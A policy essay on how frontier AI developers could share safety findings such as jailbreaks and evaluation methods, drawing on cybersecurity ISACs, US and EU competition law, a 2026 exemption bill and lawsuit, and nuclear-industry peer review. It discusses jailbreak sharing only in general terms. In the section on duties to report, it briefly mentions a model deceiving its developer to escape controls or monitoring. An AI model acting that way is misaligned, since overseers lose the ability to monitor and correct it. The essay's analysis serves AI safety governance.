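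Another version of the model seems closer to the situation of AI developers. In it, firms become less willing to share when the information would lower a rival's cost per unit, because the rival could then cut its prices. A better elicitation method could have this effect if a rival used it in its products. The Forum's rules forbid such use, but the developer that shared the method could rarely prove it had happened.

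*Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (Laube and Böhme, 2017) reviewed this research and found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial, often without testing this empirically. Cybersecurity at least has working exchanges whose records can be compared with the theory.

### How ISACs work

Companies' early record of sharing information about security incidents was poor. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody after an incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC).

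FS-ISAC, the centre for banks and other financial firms, is among the oldest of these bodies and now among the largest. Under its *Operating Rules*, a bank that spots a new kind of fraud can choose to report it. Software extracts technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, and compares them with other sources. FS-ISAC then alerts other members without naming the bank, unless the bank agrees to be named. Regulators can't use the members' channels to supervise them, although their authorised staff may take part to protect the regulators' own systems. FS-ISAC passes nothing to its government partners without the sender's permission.

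The Traffic Light Protocol sets how widely recipients may share each item. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* lists four markings. The last column below applies them to hypothetical warnings between AI developers.

| Marking | Who may see the information | Possible use between AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people the source chose | A working biology jailbreak, sent to one named person at each company |
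| AMBER | Colleagues who need it, and contractors with a duty of confidentiality | The same jailbreak, for the engineers who have to block it |
| GREEN | Also other members, trusted government bodies and infrastructure partners, but not through public channels | Advice that a type of filter is failing, without a working example |
| WHITE | Anyone, subject to copyright | An account of a flaw that every developer has fixed |

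The strictest Traffic Light Protocol marking, RED, can make a warning useless. A safety lead who receives a jailbreak report marked RED is not allowed to show it to the engineers who maintain the filters, so the sender has to include those engineers from the start. FS-ISAC avoids this problem for unmarked information by treating it as AMBER. RH-ISAC, the centre for retailers and hotels, does the same, although its *Code of Conduct* uses a version of the protocol with five markings.

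The Forum's reporting tiers set a default audience for each kind of biology information, whereas the sender chooses a traffic-light marking for each item. A developer could therefore send one jailbreak widely and restrict another without first getting its rivals to agree on a rule for all jailbreaks.

FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* reports more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries and gives examples of useful warnings. Two reports on North Koreans posing as IT workers helped one member identify a person who had applied for 12 of its jobs. Another member learned of a data breach at an outside company in time to act before the news reported it. FS-ISAC chose these examples, and the review doesn't say how many warnings members submitted. Still, thousands of firms pay to belong, which suggests they get something of value.

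Even so, members don't always share as FS-ISAC would like. In 2026 its chief executive, Valerie Abend, said the organisation had to change and asked members to put threat intelligence on its platforms in real time.

The retail centre publishes better evidence of how many members contribute. According to RH-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), 96 percent of members took part in some way and 59 percent actively shared intelligence, with nearly 20,000 shares in total. At least 37 percent therefore took part without actively sharing. Some were probably free riders, while others may have had nothing new to report. An exchange with 333 core members can function with many passive ones, because sending a warning to one more reader takes almost no extra effort, but in an exchange of six, two passive members would be a third of the group.

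### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme (AIS) made sharing much easier by letting companies and agencies exchange, for free, warnings that computers read and act on automatically. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created it in 2016. A 2015 law also protects private companies from liability when they follow its procedures for sharing, as the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) explains.

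DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, gives these figures:

| Year | Warnings and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

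The inspector general's report of September 2024 highlighted the 93 percent fall in volume between 2020 and 2022. The immediate cause was the departure of a single federal partner that had shared about nine million items. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general also blamed a lack of outreach. CISA had no finished strategy for recruiting or keeping participants, and The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* adds that information on the programme's funding was missing.

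The recovery in 2024 depended just as much on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to everyone and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Without these items, which numbered more than eight million, the year's total would have been below 2.3 million.

Many of the warnings were also of limited use. An earlier review covered 2019 and 2020, when volume and participation were both rising. It found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. The participants interviewed for the 2025 report found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 the inspector general approached gave feedback.

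In the model's terms, AIS had a low *c*, since sharing was free, automatic and legally protected. But *b* was often low too, and participants that contributed nothing could still receive warnings, so a low *c* wasn't enough to keep participants in the programme. The figures also support Meserole's preference for signal over volume, since one member could upload thousands of minor jailbreaks and make the total look healthy even if the other five sent nothing.

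### Design choices that make withholding easier to notice

The Forum could ask every member to state each quarter which of the agreed dangers it tested for, on which models, and whether any result should worry the others. At present, a company can withhold a finding by doing nothing. If it had to file a quarterly statement, an employee would have to sign a false one to withhold a finding, and a colleague or a later publication could expose it. If this raised the chance of detection from one in ten to three in ten, the bar in the model would fall from 0.87 to 0.69.

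A neutral host that ran the tests itself would make bad results harder to hide, because it would see each score without waiting for the developer to report it. This would work only for tests the members had agreed on in advance. A company could still easily hide a danger it discovered with a new test of its own.

Anonymity makes sharing easier by sparing the sender embarrassment, but it can also hide who never contributes. FS-ISAC's forum for central banks and regulators deals with this by checking where information comes from without revealing the source to recipients. In its *CERES Operating Rules*, FS-ISAC promises participants that their submissions will pose no competitive threat. A host that knows every sender could tell members how much each had contributed without linking anyone to a particular finding.

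Anonymity protects a bank among 5,000 firms far better than it protects an AI developer among six. Each recipient knows that the warning came from one of the other five companies, and the details may reveal which one. The Forum would have to reduce the burden of sharing in other ways. A standard form saves staff time, as the jailbreak rating scale may do, and the agreement's narrow scope limits what lawyers have to check.

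Rules on how members may use shared information can also limit what a developer loses by sharing it. The *Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) of CI-ISAC, an Australian centre, forbid members to use what they learn there to gain any competitive advantage over one another. The Forum instead lists permitted purposes, which leaves room for members to use information in ways that serve safety and also improve a product. The Australian wording would rule out more of these uses, but it might also discourage a developer from making a safety improvement that customers would like.

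Rewards may work better than expulsion. FS-ISAC considers how actively people share when it decides who may join its regional threat committees, which set the alert level for the industry. The Forum could reserve some benefits, such as early access to new test sets or a say in what it builds next, for members that contribute. It would still send urgent warnings to every member, so one penalized for withholding information could still fix a dangerous model.

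### Whether private channels reduce what developers publish

Supporters of private channels expect companies to use them to share findings they would otherwise keep secret, because lawyers and press officers who would veto a public paper may approve a message to five rivals. Critics worry that the same lawyers and press officers will choose the private route for findings they would once have let the company publish.

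An exchange could let its members learn more while outsiders learn less. Suppose developers make 100 safety findings a year, publish 30 and keep 70 secret. After they set up an exchange, they publish 20, share 40 privately and keep 40 secret. Each member can now learn from 60 findings instead of 30, but everyone else loses access to 10. Those 10 might matter a great deal to academics who check the methods, or to a developer outside the exchange with weak safeguards. Cotra's objection to private evidence applies here too, since researchers can't agree on sound methods for measuring risk if they never see the work.

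The threat of exclusion is weaker when members publish their findings, because an excluded company loses less. In the model, if the other five members made half of their findings public, a company outside the exchange would still receive 2.5 per round without sharing anything, only 0.5 less than it would get as a member. Even if the others always noticed withholding, the bar for sharing would rise from 0.40 to 0.80. An exchange that relies on the threat of exclusion therefore has a reason to discourage publication, even of findings that would be safe to release.

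The way an exchange counts contributions can have the same effect. At FS-ISAC, information that is already public doesn't count as a member's submission unless the member links it to something that happened at its own firm. The rule sensibly stops banks from padding their record with news articles. An AI exchange that copied it could give a developer credit for a private memo but none for a public paper with the same content. The exchange could avoid this by counting a member's own published research as a contribution.

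Private exchanges can also lead to publications. FS-ISAC's members helped produce more than 20 public papers in 2025. The Forum has published guidance based on its members' experience, but not the findings behind it. No public count appears to show whether the Forum's members published more or less of their own safety research after signing the agreement in March 2025.

The Forum could reduce the risk by attaching a review date to every item its members share. On that date, the sender would have to publish the finding or explain to the other members why publishing it was still too dangerous. FS-ISAC's rules set no expiry date for confidentiality markings, and firms remain bound by the rules even after they leave. That makes sense for a bank's private troubles, but a developer that has fixed a jailbreak often has little security reason to keep it secret.

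## Competition law and legal risk

Rival companies that exchange unpublished information about their products may break competition law (antitrust law in the US), even if they discuss only safety. The risk depends mostly on whether they share findings or agree on what they will do. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is probably legal almost everywhere, but agreeing with a rival to hold back a new model may be illegal, however good the reason. Much of the public argument in autumn 2026 did not distinguish between the two.

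### Agreements that US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law of 1890, forbids agreements between separate businesses that restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a developer that decides on its own to postpone a model, but it can apply when two developers agree to do so. A court can infer an agreement from meetings, messages and later behaviour, even if the developers never wrote one down.

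Almost every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, or *per se*, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that it did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can respond that it also had benefits, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefits in a less restrictive way.

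Courts count only benefits to competition, such as a better or cheaper product. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition improves safety along with everything else buyers care about. A developer that defended a joint pause by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would be making the same kind of argument the Court rejected.

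Customers who prove a violation can recover three times their losses, and a court can make any one of the companies pay the whole amount. Suppose an unlawful agreement cost ten million subscribers $2 of value a month for three months. Their losses would be $60 million and the award $180 million. A 1 percent chance of that award has an expected cost of $1.8 million, more than the $1 million that a warning was worth to its sender in the earlier example of a $10 billion catastrophe. The real chance of losing such a case over a plain safety warning must be far below 1 percent. But a company lawyer who approves the warning will get far more blame if it leads to a lawsuit than credit if it prevents a disaster.

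### How courts treat exchanges of information

An exchange of information can be evidence of a hidden agreement, or it can be unlawful in itself if it weakens competition. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. They had not agreed to stick to those prices, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because the exchange kept prices stable in a market with few large sellers and a standard product. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Court explained that such exchanges are not automatically illegal and can make a market more competitive. Judges therefore consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, including how recent and specific it is and whether customers can see it too.

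The small number of frontier developers raises the legal risk of sharing information. The content they share carries much less risk, because a working jailbreak or a set of biology questions includes no prices, costs or sales plans. The details around a finding are riskier. A rival can learn about a future product from a description of what an unreleased model can do, and can work out from the release date how long it has to respond. The sender can usually leave out the date without making the warning less useful.

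Confidentiality also creates legal risk, because courts tend to be more suspicious of information that sellers have and buyers don't. Developers keep jailbreaks secret to protect the public, but they would need to show that they withheld them from customers only because attackers would have seen them too.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and looser coordination called concerted practices, if these have the object or effect of restricting competition. Because the article covers associations, it could apply to the Forum's own decisions. If an agreement has an anticompetitive object, the European Commission doesn't have to prove any effect. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

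An agreement that restricts competition can still be legal if it improves production or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, includes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers would have a reasonable case that sharing a safety test meets these conditions. They would have more trouble showing that a joint delay was indispensable, since each could delay alone or ask for regulation.

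The European Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation between competitors. A single disclosure can violate the article, and the Commission presumes that a company which receives sensitive information and stays in the market will use it, unless the company publicly objects or reports the disclosure. The guidelines treat exchanges about future prices, or about future product features that matter to consumers, as among the most serious. They suggest sending data through an independent third party or restricting it to a "clean team" of staff who have no part in commercial decisions. Either precaution would suit a host that runs sensitive AI tests.

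Technical cooperation between competitors can include both legal and illegal agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over equipment that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the arrangement. The companies were able to clean the exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Similarly, frontier developers could probably agree legally on a format for test results, but not on a promise to avoid building stronger safeguards than one another.

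### Four kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

No court appears to have ruled on any of the following situations in the AI industry, so the grades are judgements based on how courts have treated other industries.

| What the developers do | Legal risk | Main reason | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak | Low | Each company learns of a flaw and decides for itself how to fix it | Agreeing which customers to cut off |
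| Share an evaluation method | Low, if they leave out product plans | Each company can test better and stays free to act on the result | Revealing what an unreleased model can do, or when it will go on sale |
| Agree on a common test before release | Moderate | A shared standard can help buyers, but can also keep out small rivals | Making a pass compulsory, or designing a test that newcomers can't afford |
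| Agree to delay a release | High | Customers have to wait for a product that competition would have given them sooner | Leaving the length of the delay open, or retaliating against a company that breaks ranks |

Sharing a warning about a jailbreak is legally safe as long as the recipients respond independently. But if three developers jointly decide to ban a customer, they may be accused of a boycott, even if each would have banned the customer anyway. This risk has limited the Forum's work against distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article, quotes Meserole's testimony that members had to take "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify copying. They had not discussed how to counter it. The exchange that Bloomberg reported in April therefore seems to have covered the signs of copying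 rather than a joint response.

Sharing an evaluation method is slightly riskier because developers usually share methods along with results. But a developer can send the questions, scoring rules and elicitation technique without naming the model that prompted the work. Recipients can then run the test and decide for themselves whether their models need more safeguards. A plaintiff might argue that companies with identical tests stop competing to build better ones. Under the rule of reason, the developers could reply that the shared test makes every participant's product safer and that nothing prevents any of them from adding its own tests.

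A common test before release is a standard. Industries routinely agree on standards, but companies have also used them to shut out rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court rejected their argument that antitrust law couldn't reach this conduct because many governments adopted the association's code. If a frontier AI test cost $5 million to run, Google could easily afford it, but the expense might put a start-up out of business, especially if large customers refused to buy a model that hadn't passed.

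Developers can reduce this danger by opening the process to other companies, explaining the criteria and leaving everyone free to ignore the result. Under the 2023 European guidelines, a standard that meets similar conditions normally raises no concern. However, a test does less for safety if a developer can fail it and ignore the result. If the companies agree to keep a failing model off the market, they come close to agreeing on a delay. A self-regulatory body such as SAFA would have to resolve this problem before setting any compulsory test.

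An agreement to delay release is the riskiest of the four because it resembles an agreement to limit output. Just Security's article, which favours an exemption, concedes that such a delay could be a per se violation. In its example, the government wants to examine models before release. A recent executive order asked for a voluntary 30-day review, and earlier reports had suggested 90 days. Several developers might be willing to give the government 90 days, but each would fear losing customers if it waited alone. They could solve that problem by agreeing to wait together, but the agreement might be illegal.

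The companies have two safer ways to reach the same result. Each can announce its own delay without consulting the others, although a rival may not follow. They can also jointly ask the government to impose a delay on everybody, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961).

### Protections that already exist

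Companies have also worried that sharing warnings of cyberattacks could violate antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, acknowledged that lawyers had advised some firms not to share such warnings with competitors. In a joint statement, they said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing. They reasoned that technical facts about an attack are very different from prices or business plans. The same is true of technical facts about a jailbreak, but the statement covers only cybersecurity. It also describes only the two agencies' intentions, so a customer or a state could still sue.

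Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets private companies exchange signs of cyberattacks, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. It's unclear how much of AI safety this covers. A jailbreak that gets a model to write working malware might qualify because the malware threatens computers, but one that gets it to explain how to grow a virus probably doesn't, because the threat is to people. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service, and someone accused of copying a model through distillation might cite that exclusion. Just Security's article concludes that the Act doesn't cover current AI risks.

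The Act has also become unreliable. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November in a stopgap funding law. MeriTalk reported that negotiators then left a longer renewal out of the annual defence bill, so the Act was due to expire again on 30 January 2026. In February, according to Cybersecurity Dive, Congress extended it to the end of September. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would extend it through the 2035 fiscal year. A company wanting to rely on the Act in December 2026 would first have to check that Congress had extended it past September.

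A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department replies in a business review letter, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The department has used these letters to approve exchanges of cybersecurity information, including one by the Electric Power Research Institute in 2000. Replies often take months, according to Just Security's article. The delay is a serious problem for an engineer who has just found a jailbreak, but much less of one for a standing arrangement like the Forum's, which could have applied for a letter about its general rules. A letter does not prevent private plaintiffs or states from suing.

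Two statutes can reduce damages in antitrust cases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Participants who notify both antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement pay only actual losses if they lose a case, instead of three times that amount. The government publishes their names and the purpose of the project. A 2004 law gives similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. According to a Just Security article, the research statute is generally unavailable because urgent contacts between researchers have no formal contract behind them. However, developers who build a test set together have time to sign a contract, and MLCommons has filed notices under the act.

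Companies used to consult the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors for general advice. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that these included "antitrust safety zones" meant to make the agencies' approach more predictable. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market, and another covered joint research if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside. The Forum's six members would have been too large for the first zone. They might have qualified for the second, depending on whether the agencies counted Chinese developers.

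The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying that the guidelines did not match later court decisions and used outdated methods of analysis (Mondaq, *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*). Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented and later complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark" (quoted in Berger, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*). The agencies opened a public inquiry on 23 February 2026, and the Justice Department asked whether information and data sharing needed more guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way in July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement since.

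### The exemption before Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an amendment on 13 July to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). One clause would let companies exchange information and assistance about certain AI risks. Another would let them exchange information to coordinate a delay or other limit on developing, testing or releasing AI, if they first notified the Attorney General in writing. Representative Bob Latta offered a very similar text in the House (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The exemption does not appear to have become law.

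On 23 July the same senators introduced a stand-alone bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It goes further than the amendment on delay by protecting agreements to delay as well as the conversations that lead to them. The risks it covers include help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, theft of models by countries such as China, and AI self-improvement that creates one of these dangers. Companies could exchange information for the purpose of "evaluating" or "testing" such a risk, so a biology test set would clearly qualify, but a test for bias would not.

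A company that relied on the bill in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served another purpose. A recipient would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. These conditions make abuse harder, but they could also prevent some of the sharing the sponsors most want. Senator Schiff's office emphasises in its summary of the bill, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Since blocking such accounts also protects Anthropic's revenue, a plaintiff could argue that the commercial purpose was more than insubstantial.

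The clause on delay has looser limits in some respects. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't need its approval or have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and the public couldn't obtain the notice under freedom of information law. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Harm to customers wouldn't be enough to stop an agreement that met the bill's conditions.

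Schiff's office lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. In the bill, that list applies only to the clause on sharing information. Companies that fixed prices as part of a delay would still lose their protection, because they couldn't show that reducing risk was their only purpose. But a plaintiff who claimed that a delay had divided the market or shut out a competitor would get less help from the bill than the office's summary suggests. European law would still apply to any agreement that affected customers in Europe.

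### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument intensified on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for the industry to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". On the same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

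Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the exchange of 12 September, and that subscribers will therefore get less for their money. They don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The court appears to have made no significant ruling by early December.

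To succeed, the subscribers must show that the companies reached an agreement and didn't merely express similar opinions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough to get such a case past its opening stage. Public messages can still form an agreement, and a proposal followed by three approving replies on one day looks more like one than four unrelated statements would. The subscribers' case is probably weakest on what happened next, because a court would find little to enforce or condemn in a general wish to slow down without terms, dates or models. Their complaint, as Huamani describes it, concerns the pace of development rather than the sharing of jailbreaks or tests.

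Officials were mostly hostile to the companies' requests. Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because such powerful companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. In August, Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) had quoted him describing competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious", so he had reason to think that customers would lose something if that competition eased.

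Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration accused them of "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to protect their position from newcomers. That accusation is weaker against a pause that binds only the leading companies, because everyone else would have time to catch up. It is much stronger against an expensive compulsory test, or a private pool of safety knowledge that newcomers couldn't join.

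The administration took a different position on sharing. According to Just Security's article, it had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. It could consistently welcome an exchange of suspicious account details and reject a joint pause. Reports about "an AI antitrust exemption" often obscured this distinction, as did the bill, which put both activities under one title. A narrower bill with only the clause on sharing would have tested whether Congress objected to safety cooperation or only to a slowdown.

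### Whether existing law is enough

Just Security's article makes the fullest case for new legislation. It argues that antitrust risk depends so much on the facts of each case that researchers can't tell in advance what is safe, and that busy researchers will often give up before asking a lawyer. It cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that, without guidance or a legal safe harbour, cautious lawyers at the leading companies would allow little contact between ordinary employees. Small developers have even less money for legal review. An agency statement would help, but it wouldn't stop private suits, and Congress still thought legislation necessary a year after the 2014 statement on cybersecurity.

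The article's writers are not neutral. They developed an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Some of their evidence comes from employees speaking off the record, who may blame the lawyers for a silence that has several causes, including the competitive pressure and personal rivalry the article mentions.

Many antitrust specialists think existing law is adequate. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several routes to joint safety work, which give them more room than the debate about a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most members of a panel the Chamber consulted in November opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One panelist warned that industries had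 often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting agencies weigh competition against other social benefits, because companies would soon ask them to consider many more such benefits. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The Chamber asked its panel about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the panel's answers have little direct bearing on sharing test methods, which is easier to defend. The Forum's history is more relevant. Its members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines, and have since exchanged jailbreaks without any special exemption. Existing law evidently allows a good deal of sharing, even if it makes companies slower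 and more cautious than they need to be.

For jailbreaks and evaluation methods, a joint agency statement modelled on the 2014 one would probably remove most of the uncertainty. If companies still shared few unfavourable results after such a statement, fear of antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle. Protection against private suits would require legislation, but the bill would protect companies less than its supporters imply. Companies would carry the burden of proof, so a plaintiff who disputed their purpose might well get to question their staff and read their messages.

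Guidance can clarify competition law but can't authorise what the law forbids, so companies that want to agree to a joint delay without a government order need Congress to permit it. Whether Congress should do so depends on how dangerous the models are and on whether private companies should decide how long everyone waits. Two developers can compare their virology tests without settling those questions.

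### Trade secrets, lawsuits and duties to report

US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that shares a private test set with rivals under a strict contract should keep this protection, but it may lose it if an employee emails the test set to a friend at another company. A rival may also sue a company that received its elicitation method if an engineer there read the method and later developed something similar independently. The company can defend itself more easily if only its safety testers saw the method and it kept a record of who they were.

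Companies may also have to disclose confidential messages in a lawsuit. In US discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A promise of confidentiality to third parties doesn't generally prevent this, though a judge may restrict who can read the documents. In the September case, subscribers who got past the opening stage could ask for the companies' messages to one another about safety, possibly including some sent through the Forum.

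Discovery gives companies a reason to avoid receiving warnings as well as sending them. If a developer received a warning about a jailbreak that works on its model, did nothing, and was sued after an attacker used it, the warning would help prove that the developer knew of the danger. A company that had never joined the exchange could claim it didn't know. The Senate bill wouldn't change this, because its secrecy provision covers notices to the Justice Department, not messages between companies.

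A warning can also lead to a duty to report. California requires large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out, so a developer wouldn't have to report a rival's test result, or its own result on the same test. But if the test prompted the developer to search its records, and it found that its model had done the same thing in ordinary use, it would have 15 days from that discovery to report the incident.

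## Peer review and industry codes in nuclear power and chemicals

US nuclear power companies and chemical manufacturers each set up a private safety programme after a disaster turned the public against their industry. The nuclear companies created a body that inspects every member, and a bad result can cost the member money. The chemical companies at first let each member assess itself, and they punished nobody. Their experience is relevant to the Frontier Model Forum, whose published rules do not specify what happens to a member that learns of a danger and does little about it.

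### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The crew there noticed in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

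The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO is a non-profit to which every operator of a US nuclear plant belongs. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident for President Carter, had made many recommendations. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the scholar Joseph Rees later grouped them under four themes: management involvement, normative systems (shared standards of conduct), learning from experience, and professionalism. INPO's work covers all four themes.

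The best-known account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. The title refers to the belief among industry leaders after Three Mile Island that an accident at the worst plant in the country could close the best one, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

INPO evaluates a plant roughly every two years, starting with a visit of about two weeks by a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities. The team watches maintenance, shift changes and exercises in the control-room simulator, and compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which are stricter than the law. The engineers on loan know where a plant is likely to cut corners because they help run one themselves, and they take good ideas back to their own plants.

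INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the rating, but it tells the other chief executives how each plant is doing. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where chief executives see performers ranked from best to worst. Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told reporters that he was always clear about what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, but less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

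A low rating also costs a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The other utilities have a direct interest in this, since they share the insurer's losses if a badly run plant has an accident.

Between visits, INPO uses a programme called SEE-IN to share what plants have learned. Its analysts collect reports of unusual events, ask plant employees for candid comments, work out what went wrong and send their findings to other operators. The most serious reports include recommendations, and the next visiting team, which includes people from other companies, checks whether the plant has carried them out. The Forum has not described any similar follow-up for the jailbreaks its members exchange.

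The people who run INPO also have the authority to act on its findings. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. At least two directors needed recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant. The Forum's board members, by contrast, mostly work in policy, governance or public affairs, and would have to persuade someone else at their company to delay a model.

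### The regulator behind INPO

INPO can embarrass a utility and raise its costs, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO twice chose to disclose its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite Rees's phrase for this power, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

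Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest how much peer pressure depends on the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect while the plant was running and earning money. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's chief executive and president both left in 1988.

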